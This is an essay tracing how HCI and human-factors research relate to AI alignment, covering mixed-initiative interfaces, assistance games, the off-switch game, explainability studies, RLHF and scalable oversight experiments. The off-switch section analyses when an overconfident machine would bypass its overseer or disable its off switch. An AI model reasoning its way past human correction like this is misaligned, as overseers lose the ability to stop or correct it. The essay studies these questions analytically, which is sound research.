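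The camera is an awkward model, as one of Shneiderman's own examples shows. During one of the 1997 debates, a colleague took photographs with his autofocus camera, and most came out blurred because the colleague did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman concluded that people need some knowledge to use automation well. The two-scale scheme is also harder to apply to long tasks. A photographer can check each picture, but someone who gives an agent a day's work has chosen not to watch each step. Maes had already accepted this lack of oversight, comparing it to leaving the details of a repair to a mechanic.

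### A rule for acting, asking and waiting

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research thought the two camps should combine their methods. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) begins with the debate between Maes and Shneiderman and lists twelve principles for systems in which either the person or the machine can take the initiative. Several address Shneiderman's objections. For example, users should be able to start and stop the automation easily, and a system that is unsure should do less but do it correctly.

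Horvitz's example is LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Its classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then create a draft appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. If it could not identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

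The choice among the three follows from expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, here scheduling a meeting. Each option has one value if the goal is present and another if it is absent. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose that the values are:

- 1 and 0 for acting, which is ideal if the user wants the meeting and a nuisance otherwise;
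- 0.85 and 0.7 for asking, which always costs a little attention;
- 0.4 and 1 for doing nothing, which leaves the user to do the work by hand if there is a meeting to arrange.

Acting is then worth p, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.15p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p.

| Probability that the user has the goal | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
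| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

Asking becomes better than doing nothing at p = 0.40, and acting becomes better than asking at about p = 0.82, so the machine should ask when p is between those values. If it could not ask, it would have to switch from doing nothing to acting at p = 0.625, where it would often be wrong.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted question does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and lowering its utility from 0.7 to 0.5 narrows the range for asking to between about 0.53 and 0.77. Users could also set the utilities or thresholds themselves. To study when to interrupt, Horvitz recorded how long several users looked at a message before they called up the calendar. The delay grew nonlinearly with the length of the message, so LookOut could wait longer when a message was longer.

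This rule turns much of the argument between Shneiderman and Maes into a question about probabilities and the values of outcomes. An error in one of Maes's film recommendations does little harm, so a system can act with only a modest probability of being right. In a cockpit, a wrong action could do great harm, so the system would have to be nearly certain before acting. But someone has to supply these numbers, and the rule provides no way to check them. Horvitz reported no experiment comparing people who used LookOut with people who did not, which is the kind of evidence Shneiderman had demanded in 1997. The rule also assumes that when the system asks the user a question, the user knows the answer. That is a safe assumption when the question is about lunch on Tuesday, but less so when it is about a change to a large computer program.

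### Assistance games and the off switch

Seventeen years later, four Berkeley researchers working on alignment arrived at a related model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They quote Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine and propose not to put in a specific purpose at all. They describe a game between a human and a robot, of a kind researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does.

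Earlier methods for learning goals from behaviour assumed that the person performs the task as well as possible while the machine watches. The Berkeley group showed that this can be a poor way to teach. In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to this person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two staples. The robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 in total. By making one of each item instead, the person gives up 0.02 but signals near-indifference, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

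Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way, but they tested this prediction about people only in simulation. A program playing the human guided a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The teaching strategy beat the ordinary demonstration on every measure. They described the experiment in terms borrowed from psychology, including a "within-subjects design", but the subjects were sets of numbers representing preferences. The study did not show whether actual users would teach like this, or whether they would understand the robot's reasoning well enough to try.

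The same four researchers then applied the approach to shut-down in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Soares and colleagues had tried to make an agent indifferent to its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* instead gave the machine an incentive to leave the switch alone. The machine is trying to serve the person but is uncertain what the person wants. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch.

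Suppose a machine can take an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a person who judges perfectly, that person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine gains from leaving the off switch in place because the person's decision carries information the machine lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

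The result depends heavily on how accurately the person judges. If the person misjudges good and bad actions alike at rate e, they block some good actions and allow some bad ones. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e, which falls to zero when e is about 43 per cent. Above that rate, the machine would do better to switch itself off.

This seemingly generous allowance for human error shrinks quickly as the machine becomes more confident. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that the action is good changes.

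| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A machine that is 99 per cent sure has reason to bypass anyone who errs more than about one time in fifty. The person should want this if the machine's confidence is justified, but an overconfident machine will ignore the person when the switch is most needed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reached the same conclusion about a machine that is too certain of the goal and knows that the human is irrational.

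The original analysis assumes that people are more likely to err when little is at stake, rather than at a single fixed rate. When the machine's uncertainty follows a bell curve, its incentive to defer is the difference between two quantities. The first is the variance of its estimate multiplied by a measure of how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the size of the machine's best estimate multiplied by the chance that the person will overrule it. Deferring is worthwhile when the machine is unsure and the person's decisions track the action's value. If those decisions bore no relation to that value, the machine would gain nothing by deferring.

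Human factors research gives some reason to doubt that people judge better when more is at stake. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot faces high stakes and an unfamiliar problem at once. Shneiderman said in 1997 that "in emergency situations, people cannot solve problems" and can do only what they have rehearsed. If he is right, people may be most likely to err in the situations that off switches are designed for. The mathematics would still hold, but deference to people would be worth less than the model predicts.

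Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In the off-switch paper's simulations, too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The machine in the paper's model also learns about the person's wishes only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another way to learn those wishes might disable the switch, learn what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

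The off-switch game has almost the same structure as Horvitz's rule: act, consult the person, or do nothing. Horvitz included a penalty for interrupting the user. The game has no penalty for waiting for an answer, and the proof that deferring is never worse relies on this. In the table's last row, consulting even a perfect judge adds only 0.2, so a small penalty for interrupting would make it better to act at once. The game also treats asking for permission and leaving the switch within reach as a single option, though they are very different for a user. A switch that is merely within reach doesn't require an answer, but it helps only someone who is watching.

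The game, in turn, covers whether a machine will let its user dismiss it, which Horvitz left out. He had no need to consider this because LookOut's users could dismiss it whenever they liked, but the Berkeley researchers were thinking about machines capable of preventing their users from doing so. They also derived the value of consulting a person from how well that person judges, whereas Horvitz asked a designer or user to choose a number. Alignment researchers would still have needed to do this work if they had applied Horvitz's rule unchanged.

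### What the alignment papers cite

The reference lists of two alignment papers give some evidence that the separation of the fields kept alignment researchers unaware of this earlier work. Neither *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with 26 references, nor *The Off-Switch Game*, with 13, cites Horvitz, Shneiderman, Maes, Licklider, Engelbart or any paper from CHI.

The lists do include work from outside AI theory, however. The 2016 paper on assistance games cites work on robots whose movements make their intentions clear to people, and a study of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults injured patients. Both papers cite Fern and colleagues' 2014 model of a digital assistant that has to infer its user's goal, which is probably the closest thing to LookOut in either list. Both also cite economists and management scholars on how employers give employees the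 right incentives. Lack of space therefore does not fully explain the missing HCI work. When the Berkeley researchers looked outside AI for ideas about one party acting for another, they went mainly to economics.

A missing citation does not prove that an idea was unknown. Horvitz and the Berkeley group both drew on decision theory, where the value of information is a standard concept, so each could have reached the comparison of acting and asking independently. The separation of AI and HCI also seems a poor explanation for why Horvitz in particular went uncited, because his work was available to AI researchers. About half of the references in his 1999 paper are to AI research. *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Horvitz, 2007) appeared in AI Magazine, which the main American AI society publishes, and presented the subject as a set of "challenges and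 opportunities for AI researchers". Two papers by the same four people are also a small sample of alignment research.

The contents of the models are better evidence than the citations. The off-switch game leaves out the cost of attention, timing, and what the person sees before deciding. Horvitz had treated the first two as central, and Wiener had raised the third. Some of these omissions are ordinary simplifications in a first theoretical paper, and the Berkeley researchers said they had kept the model as simple as possible. The possible extensions they listed included a cost for disabling the switch, a second human and uncertainty about the machine's plans, but not a cost for consulting the person.

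Researchers have recently started to join the two lines of work, largely because language models now act as assistants and have to decide when to ask questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether a chatbot asks for missing information before it answers, and deducts four points out of ten if the chatbot's questions miss the most important gap. Its rationale comes from Horvitz and from Donald Norman's account of the gulf between what users intend and what a system lets them do. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) traces mixed initiative to Horvitz and reports that designers increasingly apply its principles to alignment and oversight.

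Research on assistance games has meanwhile moved towards conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the 2016 framework to language-model agents that can either ask a question or take an action. The designer has to choose a model of how the user will respond in advance, so the quality of the help depends on how good that model is. Computing the best strategy during an interaction is also generally intractable, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They identify a class of games in which the person's first action reveals the goal, which makes an exact solution practical, and test their method on a simple block-building task.

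*When Should AI Agents Ask? Clarification Requests Under Limited Human Attention* (2026) cites Horvitz's 1999 paper, which took users' limited attention into account. The off-switch game does not include this limit.

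## Methods, publication venues and citations

NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published the Berkeley group's 2016 paper on assistance games, although the researchers had tested their prediction about human teachers only in simulation. Reviewers at CHI, an HCI conference, would probably have asked for a study with human participants. Researchers learn from reviewers what counts as evidence, and these standards can outlast the funding differences that Grudin blames for the fields' early separation. If alignment researchers adopted AI's standards, they may have neglected questions that only studies of people can answer.

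### What each field accepts as a result

AI researchers commonly report a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming tasks with automatic tests. A new method counts as progress if it scores higher than earlier ones, and anyone with the same problems and enough computing power can repeat the comparison, often within hours. Theorists may offer a proof instead. The proof about the off-switch game, for example, shows what follows from certain assumptions about a person, but not whether they are true of anyone.

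HCI researchers more often study people using a design. In a small usability test, perhaps six people try to complete set tasks, such as changing a delivery address, while a researcher watches and asks them to think aloud. Six people are too few to show how common a difficulty is, but if four of them cannot find the same button, the designer knows enough to move it. In a field study, researchers observe people using a system at home or at work, sometimes for months. Both methods are good at finding unexpected problems. However, they rarely produce a number that the next paper can beat, and findings from one office may not apply to another.

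In human factors, the standard method is a controlled experiment, ideally with trained operators in a simulator. Researchers change one feature of the equipment, keep everything else the same, and measure accuracy, speed, mental workload and situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. These experiments can support claims about cause and effect, but they are slow and expensive because trained operators, such as those who run nuclear reactors, are few and have to leave work to take part.

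### Testing whether an explanation helps

Researchers in all three fields have studied whether people use a machine's advice better when they can see the reasons for it. If a system advises a ship's officer to turn to starboard, an explanation might help the officer make a better decision, or it might just make the officer more likely to agree.

AI researchers have developed many methods for explaining a system's outputs, such as highlighting the inputs that most influenced them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many of these researchers test their explanations on people. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", which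 left 253 papers to read. Of these, 16 were off topic, 109 had no study with people, and 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original total, had one. The papers that proposed a new method without a human study nearly always reported an algorithm's performance, sometimes with a few sample outputs.

The figure of 0.7 per cent is almost certainly too low. The search phrases did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of research, so the search would have missed papers whose abstracts used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7 per cent. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users, nearly thirty times their own figure. The samples differ, and one in five is still a small minority.

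Many of the 128 human studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used college students, even when the intended users were doctors or pilots. Some researchers simply asked participants whether an output was explainable, or compared their method with an alternative with obvious mistakes.

Computational tests of explanations are also useful because people can judge whether an explanation is clear but usually cannot see whether it matches what the model did. A clear but false explanation may do more harm than no explanation. Suh and colleagues accept that algorithmic results have some value, but argue that "explainable" is a claim about an audience and that researchers have to check whether the audience understood.

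HCI researchers make that check, sometimes with disappointing results. Shen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Hua Shen and Ting-Hao Huang in which explanations that AI developers considered effective did not help people detect a model's errors. HCI researchers may also record workload and satisfaction, analyse logs of what people did, or interview participants afterwards. On the ship, they might discover that the officer reads the explanation only after completing the turn, which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

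Human factors researchers call the same feature transparency. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes a three-level model. At the lowest level, the system shows its goals and the action it proposes, such as a turn to starboard. The next level adds its reasoning, for example that the other vessel has right of way. The highest adds the expected outcome, such as how far apart the ships are likely to pass, and its uncertainty. Researchers can give operators different levels and compare how often they correctly accept or reject the advice.

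The ship example is close to a real experiment. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The workload result is useful because extra information could easily have overloaded the navigators.

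Other experiments mostly favour transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 controlled studies of transparency's effects in safety-critical work. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and made people depend more on the automation. In a few of the studies reviewed in *Transparent Automated Advice*, transparency made people more inclined to agree with the automation, so they used it less accurately.

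Human factors researchers cannot always recruit trained operators. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested novices, although it notes that studies with soldiers, nuclear plant operators and navigators have generally found improvements too. Realistic studies are harder to control. Experts at work often watch a system and decide when to step in, much like someone supervising an AI agent, rather than responding to one piece of advice at a time. This makes it hard for researchers to isolate the effect of the explanation.

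The 17 human factors experiments are few compared with the 18,254 AI papers. But in 2022, an alignment researcher who wanted to know whether showing a model's reasoning improves supervision would have found many techniques in the AI literature and direct tests of the question in the human factors literature. Some of those tests were on people whose job was to supervise machines.

### Winograd's two approaches

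Terry Winograd, who moved from AI to HCI, believed that the contrast between the fields reflected a deeper disagreement. In *Shifting viewpoints*, Winograd (2006) distinguishes a rationalistic orientation from a design orientation. *Terry Winograd's Shift from AI to HCI* (2011), a reader's summary of his work, explains that the rationalistic approach models people as cognitive machines, while the design approach focuses on how a person interacts with the environment. For example, a rationalistic researcher improving an office calendar might build a model that infers when someone wants a meeting. A design researcher might watch people at work and find that they fill their calendars to avoid meetings.

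Winograd's early work was rationalistic. As a student at MIT he wrote SHRDLU, a program that accepted typed English commands about coloured blocks on a simulated table, carried them out and explained why. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), he recalls wanting both to model human language and to make computers easier to use. He later came to see that handling ordinary language is not enough to make a computer easy to use, and that a theory of how people think could help designers fit computers to people instead of duplicating people.

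Winograd's views changed through conversations with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, and with Fernando Flores, a former member of Salvador Allende's government in Chile. Winograd and Flores published a critique of AI's assumptions in 1986. For about five years Winograd had, in his words, "no label" for his work. He settled on HCI partly because a computer science department would not accept philosophical reflection as a research programme for graduate students, and HCI gave them concrete systems to design.

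Some of Winograd's case against AI is out of date. He argued in a 1991 essay that AI programs could be relied on only in narrow, simplified domains, but language models now converse about almost anything. He was more accurate in the 2000 interview, where he predicted that progress would come from processing power and statistics rather than from new insight into how people think. His distinction between two ways of doing research does not depend on either claim.

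Winograd wrote that the contrast between rationalistic and design approaches "cuts across these communities". This complicates the historical explanation of alignment, because some researchers would probably have preferred to model people mathematically even if AI and HCI had been one field. HCI also has a rationalistic tradition, including models that predict how long a practised user will take over a task by adding up the times for keystrokes and mouse movements. In alignment, the off-switch game is rationalistic in Winograd's sense, since it represents the overseer only as a tendency to judge rightly or wrongly. Terry and colleagues' work on letting users correct a coding assistant is closer to design.

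The interview also suggests that the boundary between HCI and AI was one of many in computing. Winograd recalled that students of the linguist Noam Chomsky would turn and walk away when he told them he worked in Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory. At Stanford, the students of John McCarthy and those of Edward Feigenbaum, who built expert systems, kept to separate camps within AI.

### Who cites whom

Differences in method would matter less if researchers read and used one another's work anyway. Citations give some idea of whether they do.

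Chen (2024), in *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, examined papers published between 2010 and 2020 at three leading HCI conferences: CHI, UIST (interface technology) and CSCW (cooperative work). Chen compiled a list of 43 core HCI venues and treated a citation from anywhere else as coming from outside the field. At all three conferences, newer papers drew a smaller share of their citations from outside. Older papers have had longer to reach other fields, so Chen repeated the analysis using only citations from each paper's first five years, and the decline remained. Outside interest also fell when Chen counted citations by the year of the citing paper, from 2015 onwards.

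Chen acknowledges that the citation database is incomplete and that the list omits many HCI workshops, so some citations counted as outside came from HCI and the true outside share is even lower. Chen also acknowledges that HCI venues may have become more interdisciplinary, or may have grown so fast that their own citations far outnumbered those from elsewhere. The second possibility is less convincing for machine learning, because Feng and colleagues show that growth in the number of NeurIPS papers sped up sharply from about 2016, while CHI grew steadily.

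More seriously, Chen did not break down the outside citations by discipline. They could have come from psychology, medicine or AI, so the study cannot show whether AI researchers in particular lost interest in HCI. Chen's list of HCI venues also includes conferences on recommender systems, intelligent interfaces and human-robot interaction. If a machine-learning researcher cited a CHI paper at one of these conferences, Chen's method would count it as a citation from within HCI.

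Even in closely related fields, papers mostly cite others in their own field. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 in three branches of AI, namely machine learning, computer vision and natural-language processing. They obtained reference lists for 21,633 of the papers and compared the citations with those expected if authors chose papers from the collection at random. In 2022–2024, papers in each field cited their own field about 2.0 to 2.3 times as often as expected by chance. If vision papers made up 30 per cent of the collection, a factor of 2.1 would mean that 63 per cent of their citations within it went to other vision papers.

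Vision papers cited machine-learning papers at 1.12 times the rate expected by chance, but machine-learning papers cited vision papers at only 0.65 times the expected rate. Language and vision papers rarely cited each other, at 0.06 times the expected rate in one direction and 0.11 times in the other.

Random choice is a low baseline, since a vision researcher would be expected to find another vision paper more useful than a paper on parsing sentences. The sample also did not include HCI. Still, the sampled fields cite themselves about twice as much as chance predicts, even though they share methods, computers and often departments. A low rate of citation between alignment and HCI would therefore not be enough to show that their historical separation had done unusual damage.

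A better test would use papers on the same subject, and Suh and colleagues provide a small one. In 2017 Tim Miller and colleagues examined 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI, found that none had tested its explanations on people, and urged the field to use social science. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected for their references to human evaluation, only 11 cited this criticism. Five of those 11 had no human study, about the usual proportion. Reading the criticism apparently made little difference to what researchers did, although 11 papers are too few to be sure.

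### A review of the alignment literature

Shen and colleagues compared alignment work across the fields more directly. They began with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, drawn mainly from four HCI conferences, the leading language-processing conferences, and the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. A keyword search reduced these to 2,136. The researchers then kept the 411 papers that could help answer any of six questions, such as how developers build human values into AI or how designers support collaboration with it. Two people coded each paper and agreed on 78 per cent of their annotations, a figure not corrected for chance agreement.

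Shen and colleagues organised the papers into a framework called bidirectional human-AI alignment. One direction, aligning AI to humans, covers how people specify what they value and how developers build this into a system. The other, aligning humans to AI, covers how people learn to understand, criticise, audit and work with AI, and how their behaviour changes as a result. Criticising and auditing AI are much closer to oversight, so the second name is unfortunate, since it could suggest that people should adjust to whatever a machine does.

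Machine-learning and language-processing researchers mostly collected ratings, rankings and written language, while HCI researchers used a wider range of input, including sketches and location. Machine-learning researchers generally turned people's input into training data, while HCI researchers analysed it to understand the people who gave it. For example, if a user crosses out half of a model's draft, a developer might train the model to prefer the shorter version. An HCI researcher might ask why the user crossed it out, and learn that the text was accurate but too blunt to send to a customer.

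Few AI papers described models that learn from implicit feedback, such as the options a user discards, and few described models that adapt during use. AI researchers evaluated systems automatically far more often than with people. These gaps fit the complaint that alignment researchers neglected interaction.

But the HCI side had gaps too. Most studies of people working with AI assumed an assistant less capable than its user, so they offered little to anyone concerned with supervising a more capable system. HCI researchers worked on explaining individual AI decisions more often than on teaching people the general skills needed to use and criticise AI. They also seldom studied ratings and rankings, the feedback RLHF depends on, so an alignment researcher would not have found much HCI research on how to lay out a comparison between two answers.

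Shen and colleagues' review cannot show what proportion of alignment research ignores people, because they excluded studies without human-AI interaction and did not consider research on models' internal workings, which is a substantial part of alignment. The 411 papers they reviewed therefore overrepresent work that involves people. The review also stops in January 2024. Suh and colleagues' count is newer but covers only explanations.

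### Where alignment researchers publish

Much alignment research appears at machine-learning conferences or as preprints, which authors post online before peer review or without it. Researchers also post on the Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site run by the team behind the website LessWrong. Shen and colleagues did not search the Forum, so their review misses many of the field's conceptual arguments.

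All of these outlets favour speed. Nearly a quarter of the explainable AI papers that Suh and colleagues found were preprints, and they attribute this to the pace of AI research. A researcher with an idea for making a model admit uncertainty can run a benchmark overnight, change a setting and try again the next day. To find out whether users then make better decisions, the researcher has to design realistic tasks, obtain ethical approval, and recruit and pay participants. Van de Merwe and colleagues, for example, had to find 34 navigators, while the Berkeley group could generate 500 sets of preferences by computer. A flaw in the design of a user study may delay it by months, and by the time the results are ready the developer may have replaced the model.

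The Forum has a similar effect for a different reason. Its members can post an argument or an early result without peer review and receive detailed criticism within days. This criticism is more useful for a theoretical proposal, which the author can revise at once, than for a study with participants after the researchers have collected the data.

These incentives are a problem when researchers make a claim about people, for example that a warning will make users more careful, but test only the model. A fast experiment is the right method for studying whether a model hides its reasoning, because that work requires access to the model more than a sample of users. The evidence that publication venues cause researchers to leave users out of studies that need them is indirect. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues compared how reviewers treated similar papers with and without participants.

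Machine-learning conferences accept papers that use data from people when the data improves a model. OpenAI's "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback," published at NeurIPS in 2022, relied on paid raters to compare the model's answers.

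## People as judges of AI outputs in training

OpenAI's raters said which of two outputs they preferred, a question alignment researchers had taken up early. The researchers built a training method on the answers before they knew much about the people giving them. As outputs became harder to judge, some alignment researchers began to run experiments on the raters themselves, which is the closest alignment research has come to HCI.

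### How a comparison becomes a reward

RLHF took roughly its present form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human judgements to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn more of a reward that a programmer has defined. A game's score is a convenient reward, but it is unclear how to define one for a backflip. Most people can recognise a backflip, though, so the researchers had the system learn the reward from the judgements of people who watched it.

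Three processes run at the same time. The program acts and adjusts itself to increase the reward predicted by a separate network, the reward model. The system sends a person pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour, and the person picks the better clip, calls the two equal or says that they cannot be compared. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the comparisons collected so far. As the program improves, people see clips of its newer behaviour, which helps stop the program from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

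The raters were contractors. They read one or two sentences about the task, watched clips lasting one or two seconds, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. Each experiment with human raters took 30 minutes to five hours of their time, and the backflip took about an hour.

To turn choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for scoring things on the basis of paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the rewards for outputs A and B, then:

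P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that a person will prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 gives the output with the higher reward a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88 per cent chance. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other. Training reverses the calculation, starting from people's choices and looking for the rewards that make those choices most likely.

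Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is confident and wrong, answer B is hedged and right, and 60 per cent of raters choose A. A reward model fitted to these choices would score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More raters of the same kind would not remove the error. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.40, so a developer might still attribute the result to chance. With 10,000, the margin is about 0.04, but the reward model still favours the wrong answer. A chatbot would also maximise this reward by giving the confident answer every time, even though 40 per cent of raters preferred the other one.

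Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption corrects for accidental errors, but not for a shared tendency to trust a confident tone. In the medicine example, it makes matters slightly worse. If a tenth of the answers are random, the rest must favour A by about 61 to 39 to produce 60 per cent overall, and the difference in reward rises to 0.45.

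### The teacher and the screen

Christiano and colleagues described their method as a version of the Berkeley group's assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. In that group's office-supplies example, the person chose what to make in order to teach the robot. A rater cannot teach this way, explain a choice, or ask what the program was trying to do. The restriction was meant to keep human time to a minimum, because learning an Atari game takes thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could watch. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions, which the paper presents as a saving in "the cost of human oversight".

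The 2017 experiments still used more evidence from people than some of the work they built on. Christiano and colleagues asked for preferences in much the same way as a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, whose "human" answers came from a statistical model. The 2017 study used both real contractors and a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Later researchers made further untested assumptions about people. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes an extension of the method that assumed human demonstrations were always preferable to the program's own behaviour, an assumption that fails once the program outplays the demonstrator.

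By then, researchers in interactive machine learning had spent more than a decade studying how people teach machines. In a 2006 experiment, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to train a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving it rewards and penalties. The learning algorithm treated each reward as feedback on what the robot had just done, but people also used rewards to encourage what they wanted it to do next. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore gave them a separate way to offer guidance, and the robot learned better. The system had been misinterpreting people's feedback, and collecting more of it would not have revealed the mistake.

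The separation of HCI and AI does not easily explain why this work had so little influence on RLHF, because the findings were available within AI. Thomaz and Breazeal presented their experiment at the main American AI conference. Bradley Knox, whose TAMER system also learned from human trainers, co-wrote a 2014 review of research on people's role in such systems for AI Magazine. Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER, but they discuss its algorithm and the simplicity of its tasks, not how trainers behave. The findings did not bear on the problem the group was trying to solve, which was how to train large neural networks with a practical amount of human feedback.

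Shi's 2026 framework divides the feedback interface into five parts: which outputs the system samples, how it transforms them for viewing, what the display lets the rater do, how the rater explores the outputs before deciding, and what form the feedback takes. In 2022, for example, OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers on one screen. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so it yields much more data than a single choice. But these comparisons are closely related, and OpenAI had to process them together to stop the reward model from overfitting.

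One of Shi's examples, DxHF, changes what the rater reads. A language model splits two answers into separate factual claims, links the claims that match and fades those less relevant to the question. If a rater were comparing two summaries of a tenancy agreement and only one mentioned a penalty for moving out early, that claim would stand out because it wasn't linked to any claim in the other summary. If both summaries omitted the penalty, the rater would probably still miss it. The model could also make mistakes when extracting the claims.

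Shi compares six interfaces, two of which he helped to build. The three that AI companies used for early RLHF, including the one from 2017, have no interactive display. All six convert feedback into pairwise preferences, so a company could adopt a better interface and keep the Bradley–Terry formula. This makes the neglect of interfaces harder to defend on technical grounds. But Shi's comparison is preliminary and does not measure how much better interfaces improve the models trained with them.

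### Experiments on assisted raters

People can easily judge a backflip, but many outputs are harder to evaluate. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" named this problem "scalable oversight", and its main concern was that people don't have time to check everything a system does. Researchers later applied the term to outputs that people find too difficult to check, however much time they have. Google DeepMind introduced the term "amplified oversight" partly to separate the two meanings.

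In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides the winner. The method depends on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones, which is a matter of human psychology as well as of the machines. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wrote that uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias "can only be resolved empirically through experimentation", and that the limits of existing machine learning should not hold the experiments back, since people could play the AI debaters. They recognised this as a variant of HCI's "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person imitates a machine that has not been built yet.

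In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and Askell said the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. Within three years of the 2016 agenda, prominent alignment researchers were asking for studies of people and borrowing a method from HCI to carry them out. This is evidence against the view that alignment researchers ignored human judgement.

The experiments that followed had mixed results, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate helped in later studies, but only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code, outperformed individual human reviewers, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

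An earlier, more encouraging study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. They suggest that some participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it stops working once the person knows nothing that the model doesn't.

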